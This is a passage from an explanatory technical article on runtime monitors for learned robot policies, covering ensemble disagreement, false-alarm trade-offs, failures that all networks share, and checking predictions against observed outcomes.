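In the last row, the fallback causes more failures after false alarms than it prevents after correct ones. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback from the states in which alarms occur, including false alarms.

### Failures without disagreement

When all the networks make the same mistake, their disagreement may be no higher than in successful runs. In that case, the monitor detects the resulting failures only at its false-alarm rate. If these failures make up a quarter of the total, a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate that catches 95 per cent of the other failures detects 72.5 per cent overall. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the failures caused by shared mistakes, but the false-alarm rate would rise by the same amount.

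Monitors that use a single policy have a similar weakness. STAC can detect erratic actions, but not a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that answers questions about the robot's progress from video. The model can detect that the robot is not completing its task, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

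A monitor can also miss a problem because its inputs contain too little information. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues made the instructions for ten simulated tasks vaguer while keeping the camera images the same. Uncertainty estimates based on the inputs to the policy's last layer barely changed. When they also used the policy's encodings of the images and instruction, uncertainty rose with vagueness for all but one estimator.

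A monitor can detect an error that all the networks share by comparing their predictions with what happens next. On polished stone, the delivery robot would slow down less than every network had predicted, and its wheel sensors or laser scanner could measure the difference. But the robot would already be braking, so the comparison would prevent a collision only if there were still enough room to stop or steer away.
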